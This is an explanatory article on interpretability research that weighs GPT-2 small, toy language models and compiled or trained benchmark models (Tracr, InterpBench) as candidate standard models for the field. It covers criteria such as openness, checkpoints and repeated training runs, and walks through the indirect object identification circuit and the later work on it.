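# Choosing a standard model for transformer interpretability: size, openness and repeated training runs

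## What a standard model is for, and the criteria proposed for one

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the network's internal components and the connections between them. Most of this work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, but researchers have not agreed on a transformer to study together. When different groups explain a behaviour in different networks, it often stays unclear whether their explanations would have matched had they studied the same one. Interpretability could use a model system, as biology uses the fruit fly. This would be a network that many researchers agree to study in depth, so that their results build on each other.

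### Transformers and training runs

A transformer language model takes in text and produces a score for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so the vector at each position is a running total of the layers' contributions so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

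Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. In "Anna put the kettle on because she wanted tea", a head working at "she" might read from "Anna" and copy information about Anna to that position. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately, and the units inside it are called neurons. If the residual stream enters a layer as x, it usually leaves as x + a + m, where a is the sum of the heads' outputs and m is the MLP's output. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into scores for the next token. The numbers that determine these computations are the model's parameters, or weights. A small language model may have a hundred million parameters, and a large one may have hundreds of billions.

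A training run begins with random weights. The training program feeds the model some text, compares its scores with the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The main random choices are the initial weights and the order of the data, and a single number, the seed, fixes both. Training the same design on the same text with another seed produces a network that is usually about as skilled as the first but has different weights throughout. Each network produced by a training run is called an instance. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

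### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

The vocabulary researchers use for the inside of a network comes largely from work on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the basic unit of a network is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. In this view, a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, the values that the layer's neurons take for a given input. Sometimes that direction is a single neuron. Weights connect features, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them.

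Olah and colleagues' simplest worked example is a curve detector in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its early layers contains neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. These neurons receive input from cruder curve detectors earlier in the network. The weights from a crude detector to a full one with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, and the positive weights in that grid lie along a curve. So the full detector becomes active when the crude ones find short pieces of curve at the right places along the arc. Crude detectors for the opposite orientation connect to it with negative weights and suppress it. They tested this reading by setting all the weights by hand according to their understanding of the algorithm, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

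Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five, a researcher has to disentangle 25 possible connections instead of one. Olah and colleagues proposed superposition as the explanation. In superposition, the network spreads a feature over several neurons that also represent other features, which lets it fit in more features than it has neurons.

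The usual tool against superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network whose job is to rewrite the activations of the first. Given an activation vector x, it finds

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, each f(x) is the strength of that feature for the input x, and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and large strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. The method therefore reconstructs each input as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In October 2023, the AI company Anthropic used it to extract what its *Transformer Circuits Thread* called "a large number of interpretable features" from a one-layer transformer.

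### Why biologists keep to a few species

Model organisms are non-human species that are easy to breed and keep in the laboratory, and that biologists study extensively in the hope that the findings will apply to other organisms. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* takes this definition from the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli. Biologists chose these species largely for convenience. In his introduction to *Non-model model organisms*, the cell biologist Wallace Marshall writes that researchers typically picked them because they were smaller, simpler and faster growing than humans or trees.

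Once enough laboratories have settled on a species, they have further reasons to stay with it. *Caenorhabditis elegans and Drosophila melanogaster as Model Organisms in Biofactor Research* lists the accumulated knowledge, established methods, databases, and stock centres that supply the animals. Newcomers can use all of these. Some strains are also so genetically uniform that two laboratories with conflicting results can rule out genetic differences between their animals as the cause. The common laboratory mouse C57BL/6J is one of these inbred strains, which do not occur in nature. Research can concentrate on more than one species, and the US National Institutes of Health listed 13 model organisms when *The Time Is Right to Focus on Model Organism Metabolomes* appeared.

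Biologists have not settled how far findings from a model organism carry over to other species. Athéa and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, observe that such generalisation rests mostly on assumptions. Shared ancestry makes it plausible, but no more than that, that a process in a worm also occurs in a mammal. The machinery that cells use to release substances is strikingly similar in single-celled organisms and at human nerve endings, but mouse and human synapses differ in some key proteins, although mice are far closer relatives. One single-celled relative of animals even has a well-conserved version of a gene for an important synaptic protein, but there the protein sits in the cell nucleus and does an unrelated job. Athéa and Heck conclude that biologists do better to estimate how widely a result applies afterwards, by comparing several organisms, than to infer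 it in advance from the family tree.

Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2026), in *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms*, distinguish between how many phenomena a mouse is good for studying and how many other species share a particular phenomenon. They argue that the range of species a result applies to must be judged for each finding, not for the mouse as a whole. One result might hold only for mouse-like rodents, another for all mammals, and another for all animals. By the same reasoning, there is no single answer to whether a given transformer is representative, because one of its circuits may appear in every other transformer and another in none.

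### InceptionV1 and the universality hypothesis

Researchers studying image models did have something like a standard model in InceptionV1. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* recounts that it became known for winning the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, which involved sorting photographs into categories. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one by one. Olah and colleagues started doing so with volunteers in an open collaboration. They sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families, such as curve detectors and colour-contrast detectors, and made the catalogue free to download.

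Four years later, Gorton (2024) drew on that catalogue in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* to test whether sparse autoencoders, which had worked on language models, would also work on images. She trained them on the same five layers and could compare the results with the catalogue's detailed descriptions of curve detectors. The autoencoders recovered features that closely matched the known detectors and found others at orientations where the earlier work had left gaps. One neuron in the catalogue responded to curves in two very different directions, and its discoverers had suspected superposition. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into two clean single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. When she raised the penalty on feature strengths, the leftover shrank and the two clean features grew, which suggests that the leftover was a fault of the autoencoder. She describes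 the paper as a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey, so it is better evidence for the usefulness of a shared network than for the general reliability of sparse autoencoders.

A footnote in the same paper shows why researchers who share a model need exact copies of it. Gorton used a version of InceptionV1 that had been ported from another software framework. When she checked it against the original, she found small differences in one normalisation step that significantly changed the model's behaviour. Without the check, she would have compared her features with a catalogue of features from a slightly different network.

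Unlike flies and humans, two neural networks have no common ancestor unless one began as a copy of the other. They may share a design, training data and a training method, but it is unclear whether that is enough for findings to carry over. Olah and colleagues gave the optimistic answer, which they called universality, as the last of their three claims about networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

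By their own account, Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They had also seen a couple of low-level features form in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, and form repeatedly in plain networks trained from scratch. Earlier researchers had reported that neurons in different networks correlate, but this is weak evidence because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would also correlate, despite being different features. To demonstrate the claim properly, according to Olah and colleagues, researchers would need to characterise several features carefully, show that those features form in many models, and then show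 that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of features and look for its entries in any new model. If it is mostly false, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where only some lessons transfer. This matters when choosing a standard model because, with no universality at all, a deep study of one transformer would teach researchers very little about any other.

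### The criteria of 2022

Later discussion takes up a list of requirements from *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a post by the interpretability team at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. The post summarises conversations with researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, though the team warned that it might not represent all of them accurately. The team noted that InceptionV1 had served as a model system for image classifiers but that none had emerged for transformers, and suggested four criteria for one.

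The first criteria are size and ease of use. Large models learn more interesting things, but many researchers cannot run or analyse them. Conjecture therefore expected that the field would want several model systems of different sizes. It also asked that they be open source, so that people in different organisations, or in none, could study the same network. "Open source" can mean that a model has open weights, so anyone can download its parameters, or that it is fully open, with its checkpoints, training data and code public as well.

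A standard model should also come in multiple instances trained from different seeds. A claim about what transformers of some type learn is a claim about many possible training runs, and a study of one instance has a sample size of one. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that averaging over seeds treats the peculiarities of each seed as noise. Researchers seldom state this choice explicitly. It is reasonable if the question is what training tends to produce, but it would be a strange choice for someone who has to vouch for one particular deployed model. The same paper notes that seeds also affect interpretability tools, since sparse autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn different features.

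The training process should also be replicable. Conjecture wanted many checkpoints and a record of which data the model saw at each step, so that researchers could rerun the training exactly. It had in mind a recent finding by Anthropic researchers that induction heads form within a short phase of training, along with a visible drop in the model's error. Induction heads are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Researchers need checkpoints to study this phase because they can't see it from the finished weights.

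Biderman and colleagues give two more reasons to want checkpoints. The first is that checkpoints let researchers study how features of a network arose during training. Some image networks contain neurons that fire for only one category of output. Experiments showed that these neurons, which had seemed ideal to study, damage performance, and a study of the training process then explained them as a remnant of its early stages. The second is that a checkpoint from before training serves as a control. Sparse autoencoders yield plausible-looking interpretations even of a network with random weights, so without this control a researcher may mistake patterns in the text for patterns in the model.

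The last item on Conjecture's list is a trade-off between ease of interpretation and typicality, which is how closely the studied model resembles the models the findings are meant to apply to. Some designs, such as SoLU networks, seem easier to interpret than ordinary transformers, but hardly anyone deploys them, and findings from them may not hold for ordinary transformers.

### Where the criteria conflict

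Conjecture recognized that cost would limit multiple instances to smaller models. Training cost grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so one run at 7 billion parameters costs about as much as a hundred runs at 70 million on the same text. The hundred small instances allow statistical comparisons across training runs, but researchers can't use them to study abilities that only the larger model has.

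Checkpoints also add to the storage needed, since each is a full copy of the weights. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, a hundred checkpoints of it take up 1.4 terabytes, and ten instances with a hundred checkpoints each take up 14 terabytes. A university group can store that much, but a student can't download it in an afternoon, and a standard model is supposed to be easy to use.

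Replicability conflicts with typicality for a different reason. The most widely used models come from companies that don't publish their training data or intermediate checkpoints, and often don't publish the weights either. Fully open models usually come from organisations with smaller budgets or different goals. So the models that can be studied most thoroughly tend to differ from the ones people most want to understand. How much this difference matters again depends on universality.

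The 2022 list does not mention a conflict between choosing a model that has been studied extensively and choosing one that is typical of current transformers. Part of a model system's value is the work others have already done on it, which takes years to accumulate. Fruit flies stayed much the same while geneticists did that work, but transformer design has kept changing, so the network with the largest literature is likely to be one of the older and less typical ones. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* describes biologists' preference for certain species as partly pragmatic, a matter of fit with existing expertise, infrastructure and past success. Interpretability researchers who stay with an old model for its tools and literature are making a similar choice, but the systems they want to understand change faster.

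### Still no agreed model

The 2025 survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* restated the list of desirable properties and reported that researchers had reached no consensus on which model to use. It did so in its discussion of validation, which means testing whether a proposed explanation of some component is correct. Conjecture had likewise discussed model systems as one way for researchers to avoid fooling themselves. On this view, a model system is mainly useful for checking explanations, as InceptionV1's catalogue was for Gorton, though some people in the field think the search for one is a distraction from engineering goals.

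The survey's heading for the passage uses the term "model organisms", which has a different meaning in much of the recent safety literature. There, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known trait, often an undesirable one, so that they can test whether their methods detect it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses the term in this way, and its subtitle states that the interpretability of such models depends strongly on the training method. "Planted-behaviour model" is a clearer name. These models are useful because their makers know what they put in, and a laboratory may build dozens for a single experiment. The value of a model system comes instead from many people studying the same network, and nobody chose what that network learned. A paper that announces new model organisms has therefore not necessarily proposed a standard model.

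No consensus appears to have been announced since the 2025 survey, and two later papers suggest that the situation has not changed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most models are released without checkpoints or versions trained from other seeds. It adds that the available models are a poor sample of possible models, because specific research or commercial interests determined which ones exist. It names the Pythia and OLMo 2 models as partial remedies and expects that a full remedy would require coordination between institutions. It also says, sensibly, that a study need not test every kind of generality at once. For example, a study of how a mechanism develops across seeds needs checkpoints, but a study of whether the mechanism occurs at a consistent position in the network may not.

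Biderman and colleagues, writing for a machine-learning conference in the summer of 2026, say that the typical circuit analysis still examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019, they usually don't know whether the same circuit exists in the next size up, in a copy trained from another random seed, or halfway through training.

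## GPT-2 small, released as a single instance

GPT-2 small is the closest thing transformer research has had to InceptionV1. Researchers have explained parts of it in more detail than those of almost any other language model. OpenAI released only one trained copy and published neither the training data nor intermediate checkpoints.

### A model that runs on a laptop

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. It has about 124 million parameters, though some papers list 117 million. It can do very little by current standards. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested it on four kinds of task in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. It supplied the right name 92% of the time in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", but it got every addition wrong and answered only 3% of grade-school science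 questions correctly. On multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object it scored 6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it seldom replied with one of the four letters.

GPT-2 small takes very little compute to run. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran 300 prompts through it on a MacBook Pro and recorded the activations in about ten minutes. They didn't need to train a sparse autoencoder because Joseph Bloom had already published a set for the model's residual stream, one for each layer, each with 24,576 features. The website Neuronpedia lists these features with automatically generated labels, so a newcomer can look up what a feature might represent.

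The main software for such work is TransformerLens, a Python library by Neel Nanda and Bloom. It loads published models into a common format and lets the user read or overwrite any activation while the model runs. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses GPT-2 small for its examples. One of them compares two prompts that differ in a single word. In the clean prompt Mary gives away a bottle of milk, so the next word should be "John", and in the corrupted prompt John is the giver. The model's score for "John" minus its score for "Mary" is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. The notebook then reruns the corrupted prompt many times, each time overwriting the residual stream at one layer and one position with its value from the clean prompt, and calculates

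share recovered = (patched + 2.738) / (4.276 + 2.738)

In this technique, called activation patching, a result of 0 means that overwriting the vector made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Patching works only at the giver's name in the early layers and only at the last word in the late layers. The information about who is giving must therefore move from the name to the last word, and it does so in layers 7 and 8.

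### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained which heads move that information and what they do with it. Earlier studies had mostly either explained simple behaviours of small models or described complicated behaviours of larger ones in broad terms. The team, mainly at Redwood Research, wanted to explain in detail something that a real language model does with ordinary English. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the result perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. The paper's code is in a repository called Easy-Transformer, the earlier name of TransformerLens, so the circuit and the library developed side by side.

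The task is to complete sentences such as

After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to

with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences it averaged 3.56, and the correct name beat the other one 99.3% of the time. They claimed that the model follows a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

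The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Reads mainly from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
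| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

The previous-token heads first record in the residual stream at "went" that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position. The induction heads provide the same information indirectly, by attending from the second "John" to "went", using the previous-token heads' record that "went" follows "John". Induction heads normally copy the word they attend to, but here their output only indicates that the name has occurred before and where it first appeared.

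Next, at the final word "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read from the second "John" and pass on two signals, the name itself and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in outputs from sentences where one or both were wrong. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to Mary's position, and t is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it carries an unrelated name, and −1 if it carries Mary's. The position of the repeated name therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

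These signals lead the name movers to attend to "Mary" rather than either occurrence of "John", and to copy "Mary" to the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues simulated each name mover's output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedging saves the model from large errors when it is wrong.

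They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. It replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to a chosen destination. A large fall in the logit difference means the path carries something important. They found the name movers by testing paths to the final scores, then the S-inhibition heads by testing paths to the inputs that steer the name movers' attention. They repeated this step until they reached the heads that act at the word "went".

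Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying. They kept the eight with the largest effect and named them backup name movers. They suspected that this behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. When removing a component has a small effect, then, the component may do little, or something else may have replaced it.

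### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contain three different names. These averages keep the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but remove the information about which name occurred twice. F(X) is the mean logit difference when only the components X remain intact, M is the full model, and C is the circuit.

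Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the model's performance. The gap between F(M) and F(C) was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. This is a fairly weak test, because Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit that left out the backup and negative heads, and it came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses. If a network had two separate circuits that could each do a task, a researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score but miss half the mechanism. A complete circuit should therefore keep matching the model when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small. There are far too many subsets to check them all, but the differences were small for random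 subsets and for whole classes of heads. The naive circuit did visibly worse on these tests. However, a greedy search for bad cases found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, which is nearly the model's entire score. Those subsets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could identify what was missing.

To test minimality, or whether each head is needed, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head's removal affect the result. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing 8.10 as well lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the model's score, but some barely did. Removing backup head 9.0 lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

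All three tests leave the MLPs in place. Knocking out every MLP after the first layer makes the model prefer the wrong name, so these later MLPs do something essential that the circuit doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that the circuit failed the greedy test.

### What later papers did with the circuit

Because the 2022 paper gave the index of every head, other researchers could start from specific heads and claims. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined what negative name mover 10.7 does across ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect remained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's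 training data. The hedging that Wang and colleagues had seen in one type of sentence was thus one case of the head's general behavior.

Copy suppression also explains part of the odd result with the backup heads. Once the name movers are removed, nothing earlier in the network promotes "Mary", so the negative heads have nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the recovery to this effect, while the backup heads work by some other mechanism. They also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout is less likely to be the whole explanation.

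The faithfulness score needed correcting. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, pointed out that the circuit specifies connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues had tested it by knocking out whole heads. When Miller and colleagues knocked out connections instead, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from a single other sentence instead of averages lowered the scores. Even under the original procedure, scores varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Some of these choices have no right answer, because each procedure in effect tests the circuit on a slightly different task. Averages preserve the information that a name is due, so the circuit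 need not include the heads that work this out, whereas setting outputs to zero would force it to include them.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the algorithm by inserting "Mary was happy" before the second clause. Both names then occur twice, so the rule of discarding repeated names gives no answer. Wang and colleagues had found that, on similar sentences, the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with under 1% normally. Nainani and colleagues also ran the isolated circuit, which did better than the whole model, with a logit difference of 2.722 against 2.118. With a third "Mary", the gap grew, to 3.174 for the circuit against 1.227 for the model.

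The knockouts were responsible, because the circuit includes only one route into the heads that detect repetition, and it starts at the second "John". With all other routes removed, those heads can't respond to the repeated "Mary", and the circuit gets the right answer without determining which name to discard. In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits for the new sentences from scratch, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% of the connections in common. The list of heads has therefore held up well, but the three-step algorithm seems to describe what they do on only one type of sentence.

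Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small's failure rate also depends on the object in the sentence. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. The sparse autoencoder feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the double meaning of "keys" was causing the failures. But removing that feature didn't help. In five repetitions with newly generated prompts, the high failure rate recurred every time, but a different feature was most strongly associated with failure in four of them. Their overall accuracy of 79.7% is not comparable with the 99.3% of Wang and colleagues, who only checked which of two names scored higher. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted anything other than the correct name as a failure, so a sensible continuation such as "gave the keys to the driver" would count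 as one.

This record is decent evidence that studies of a shared network can build on each other. Miller and colleagues could rerun the same circuit under different knockouts, and Nainani and colleagues could trace an anomaly to head 8.6, because they had the same weights as Wang and colleagues.

### How GPT-2 small scores on the criteria

Few models are better than GPT-2 small on size and ease of use, and no other language model has a better-studied circuit. But it fails on replicability and on instances, since only one was released. Its weights are open, but the model is not fully open. OpenWebText imitates its training data, but researchers can't use it to determine which documents the model saw or in what order.

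With only one instance, researchers can conclude that a transformer can solve the task with name movers and S-inhibition heads, but not how often training produces such heads, or whether three name movers and two negative ones are typical numbers. GPT-2 medium can't serve as a second instance because it differs in size. Still, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models (2023)* found name movers there too, and most of those heads also did the copying in a task about the colours of objects. Wang and colleagues' brief look at GPT-2 medium suggested more complex behaviour, since some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name.

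Researchers also can't test claims about how the circuit arose. With checkpoints, they could see whether the induction heads formed before the S-inhibition heads that rely on them, and whether the backup heads appeared together with the name movers or later. With the original data and code, they could repeat the run without dropout to test whether dropout led to the backup heads, as Wang and colleagues suspected. Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2 small fill some of these gaps, but they are different networks, so the head numbers in the table above don't apply to them.

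It is harder to judge how typical GPT-2 small is. Mueller and colleagues warn that such a small model may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger ones that have seen more data. In GPT-2, each attention head has its own keys and values, the vectors that determine what other positions can find and copy. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, with three Pythia models, which use the older design. On indirect object identification, disabling a single head did at least 80% of the possible damage in every Qwen model. Reaching that level took two to five heads in the Pythia models.

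That would make GPT-2's spread-out circuit a poor guide to current models. But the two families also differ in their data and training, as Venkatesh acknowledges. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer, and disabling a head in that layer ruins factual recall too. The critical head may do some basic job that every task depends on. If so, its importance would be weak evidence of how Qwen identifies indirect objects.

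### Current use, and the worry about a single test case

GPT-2 small is still in use but is no longer the default for everything. *MIB* and the circuit-finding competition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task (2025)* both include it alongside Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Both consider only tasks on which a given model is at least 75% accurate. By the *MIB* scores, GPT-2 small qualifies only for indirect object identification, so arithmetic and question answering are studied in the larger models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists work on a broader range of models and model families among the field's needs. These are examples, not a count of papers, so they don't show how far GPT-2 small's share of research has fallen.

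Researchers who keep developing methods on one circuit in one network may end up with methods that are good mainly at finding that circuit. Mueller and colleagues raise this concern about overused tasks, and it applies just as much to an overused model. Developers of automatic circuit finders sometimes score them by how closely they reproduce a circuit that people found by hand. Miller and colleagues showed that this score can mislead if the automatic and manual searches used different knockouts. AI systems that do interpretability research also have the answer in their training data, so a test on this circuit can't easily show whether an agent found the circuit by investigating or remembered it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents (2026)*, OpenAI's GPT-5 recites the circuit from memory, including the head numbers, and credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

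Wang and colleagues answered the general worry by comparing GPT-2 small to a model organism. They expected that a detailed description of one case would reveal phenomena that also occur elsewhere. Work on self-repair gives this some support. McDougall and colleagues describe the backup heads as the first known example of self-repair, and researchers have since studied the effect in larger models of different design. A phenomenon first seen in GPT-2 small can therefore be a useful lead if researchers then look for it in other networks.

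The practical remedy for methods is to test them on other models and tasks as well. *MIB* uses two heavily studied tasks and two that researchers had mostly neglected. Its private test set for indirect object identification also contains names and objects absent from the public one. Testing with new names can expose a method that has memorised the public sentences, but the other three models are needed to detect one that works only on GPT-2's weights.

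## Toy models and models built to be easier to interpret

Researchers have explained only a few behaviours in detail, even in GPT-2 small. Some therefore study transformers that are even smaller or are designed to be easier to interpret. These models are small and easy to use but less typical, so their value depends on how much of what researchers learn from them also holds for ordinary transformers.

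### Nanda's twelve toy language models

A toy language model learns to predict text in the same way as a large one but has only a few layers. Neel Nanda trained and released twelve, with one to four layers each, and TransformerLens can load any of them by name. About a fifth of their training data is Python code, which is more regular than English and so offers simpler behaviours to study.

There are three versions at each depth. One has attention heads and no MLPs. Another has MLPs with the standard GELU activation function, which passes large positive inputs to a neuron almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The third uses SoLU, a function that Anthropic researchers designed to make neurons easier to interpret. It turns a neuron's input xᵢ into

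SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. The neurons therefore compete. If four neurons receive the inputs 4, 1, 1 and 1, GELU gives about 4.00, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.84, while SoLU gives 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. With fewer neurons active at once, each is more likely to stand for one thing. But this is only a tendency. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, repeat a warning from SoLU's designers that quieter activations can hide a neuron's extra meanings without removing them.

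The advantage of a toy model is clearest with one layer. Nothing reads a neuron's output there except the final step that turns the residual stream into scores, so neuron i adds roughly

aᵢ (wᵢ · uₜ)

to the score of token t. Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation, wᵢ is the vector it writes to the residual stream, and uₜ is the direction that the model converts into a score for t. A researcher can read from the weights alone which tokens the neuron promotes. In a twelve-layer model, the same neuron might act mainly through later layers, and this sum would miss most of its effect.

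Nanda acknowledges that the goal is to understand real models, ideally very large ones, but gives two reasons to study toy models. First, they can contain basic circuits that recur in larger models. Induction heads, for example, were first found in two-layer attention-only models. Second, researchers can learn from them how to reverse engineer a transformer. The idea of treating the residual stream as the central object came from work on toy models and has held up well. Nanda concedes that some techniques that work on toy models work less well on larger ones. He guesses that enough carries over to justify a lot of work on toy models, provided that researchers keep checking whether it does.

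Because the twelve models differ in depth, researchers can also look for tasks that a three-layer model can do but a two-layer model can't, and study what the extra layer contributes. They can't use the set to study variation between training runs, because it contains only one instance of each design.

### Programs compiled into weights

Even in a toy model, researchers have no known correct answer to check against when two methods find different circuits. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides one by compiling a short, human-readable program into the weights of a standard transformer. Its examples include programs that count how often tokens occur, sort a sequence, and check whether parentheses match.

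Suppose a researcher compiles a transformer from a program that reports, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The network needs one component that writes 1 for each "x" and 0 otherwise, and one attention head that averages those numbers over all positions up to the current one. Everything else can stay at zero. The researcher can then run a circuit-finding method on the network and count how many of the two components the method finds and how many irrelevant ones it includes. With GPT-2 small, the researcher can only compare the result with a circuit that people found by hand, which may be incomplete.

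Compiled weights are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. A method could score well by exploiting this sparsity and then fail on a trained network.

Gupta and colleagues instead train a network to carry out a known program. Their technique builds on the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. They replace one component's activation with its activation on a second input, and make the same swap in the program at the step the component is meant to perform. Training penalises any difference between the network's output and the program's, which pushes the component to perform that step.

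That alone isn't enough, because the training doesn't test components that have no assigned step. If the program computes 3x + 2, the assigned component might do only part of the calculation while unassigned components do the rest, and the answer would still be right. So Gupta and colleagues also swapped activations in the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. They trained each model in the main set until it passed both swap tests every time on held-out inputs.

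InterpBench contains 86 such models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The other carries out a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit in six layers with four heads each. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the program-based models and the indirect object identification model to compare methods for finding circuits. An earlier comparison had left it unclear whether ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter, was better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to switch off. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better than the version of probing that switches off whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). A much quicker method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a refined version came close to ACDC.

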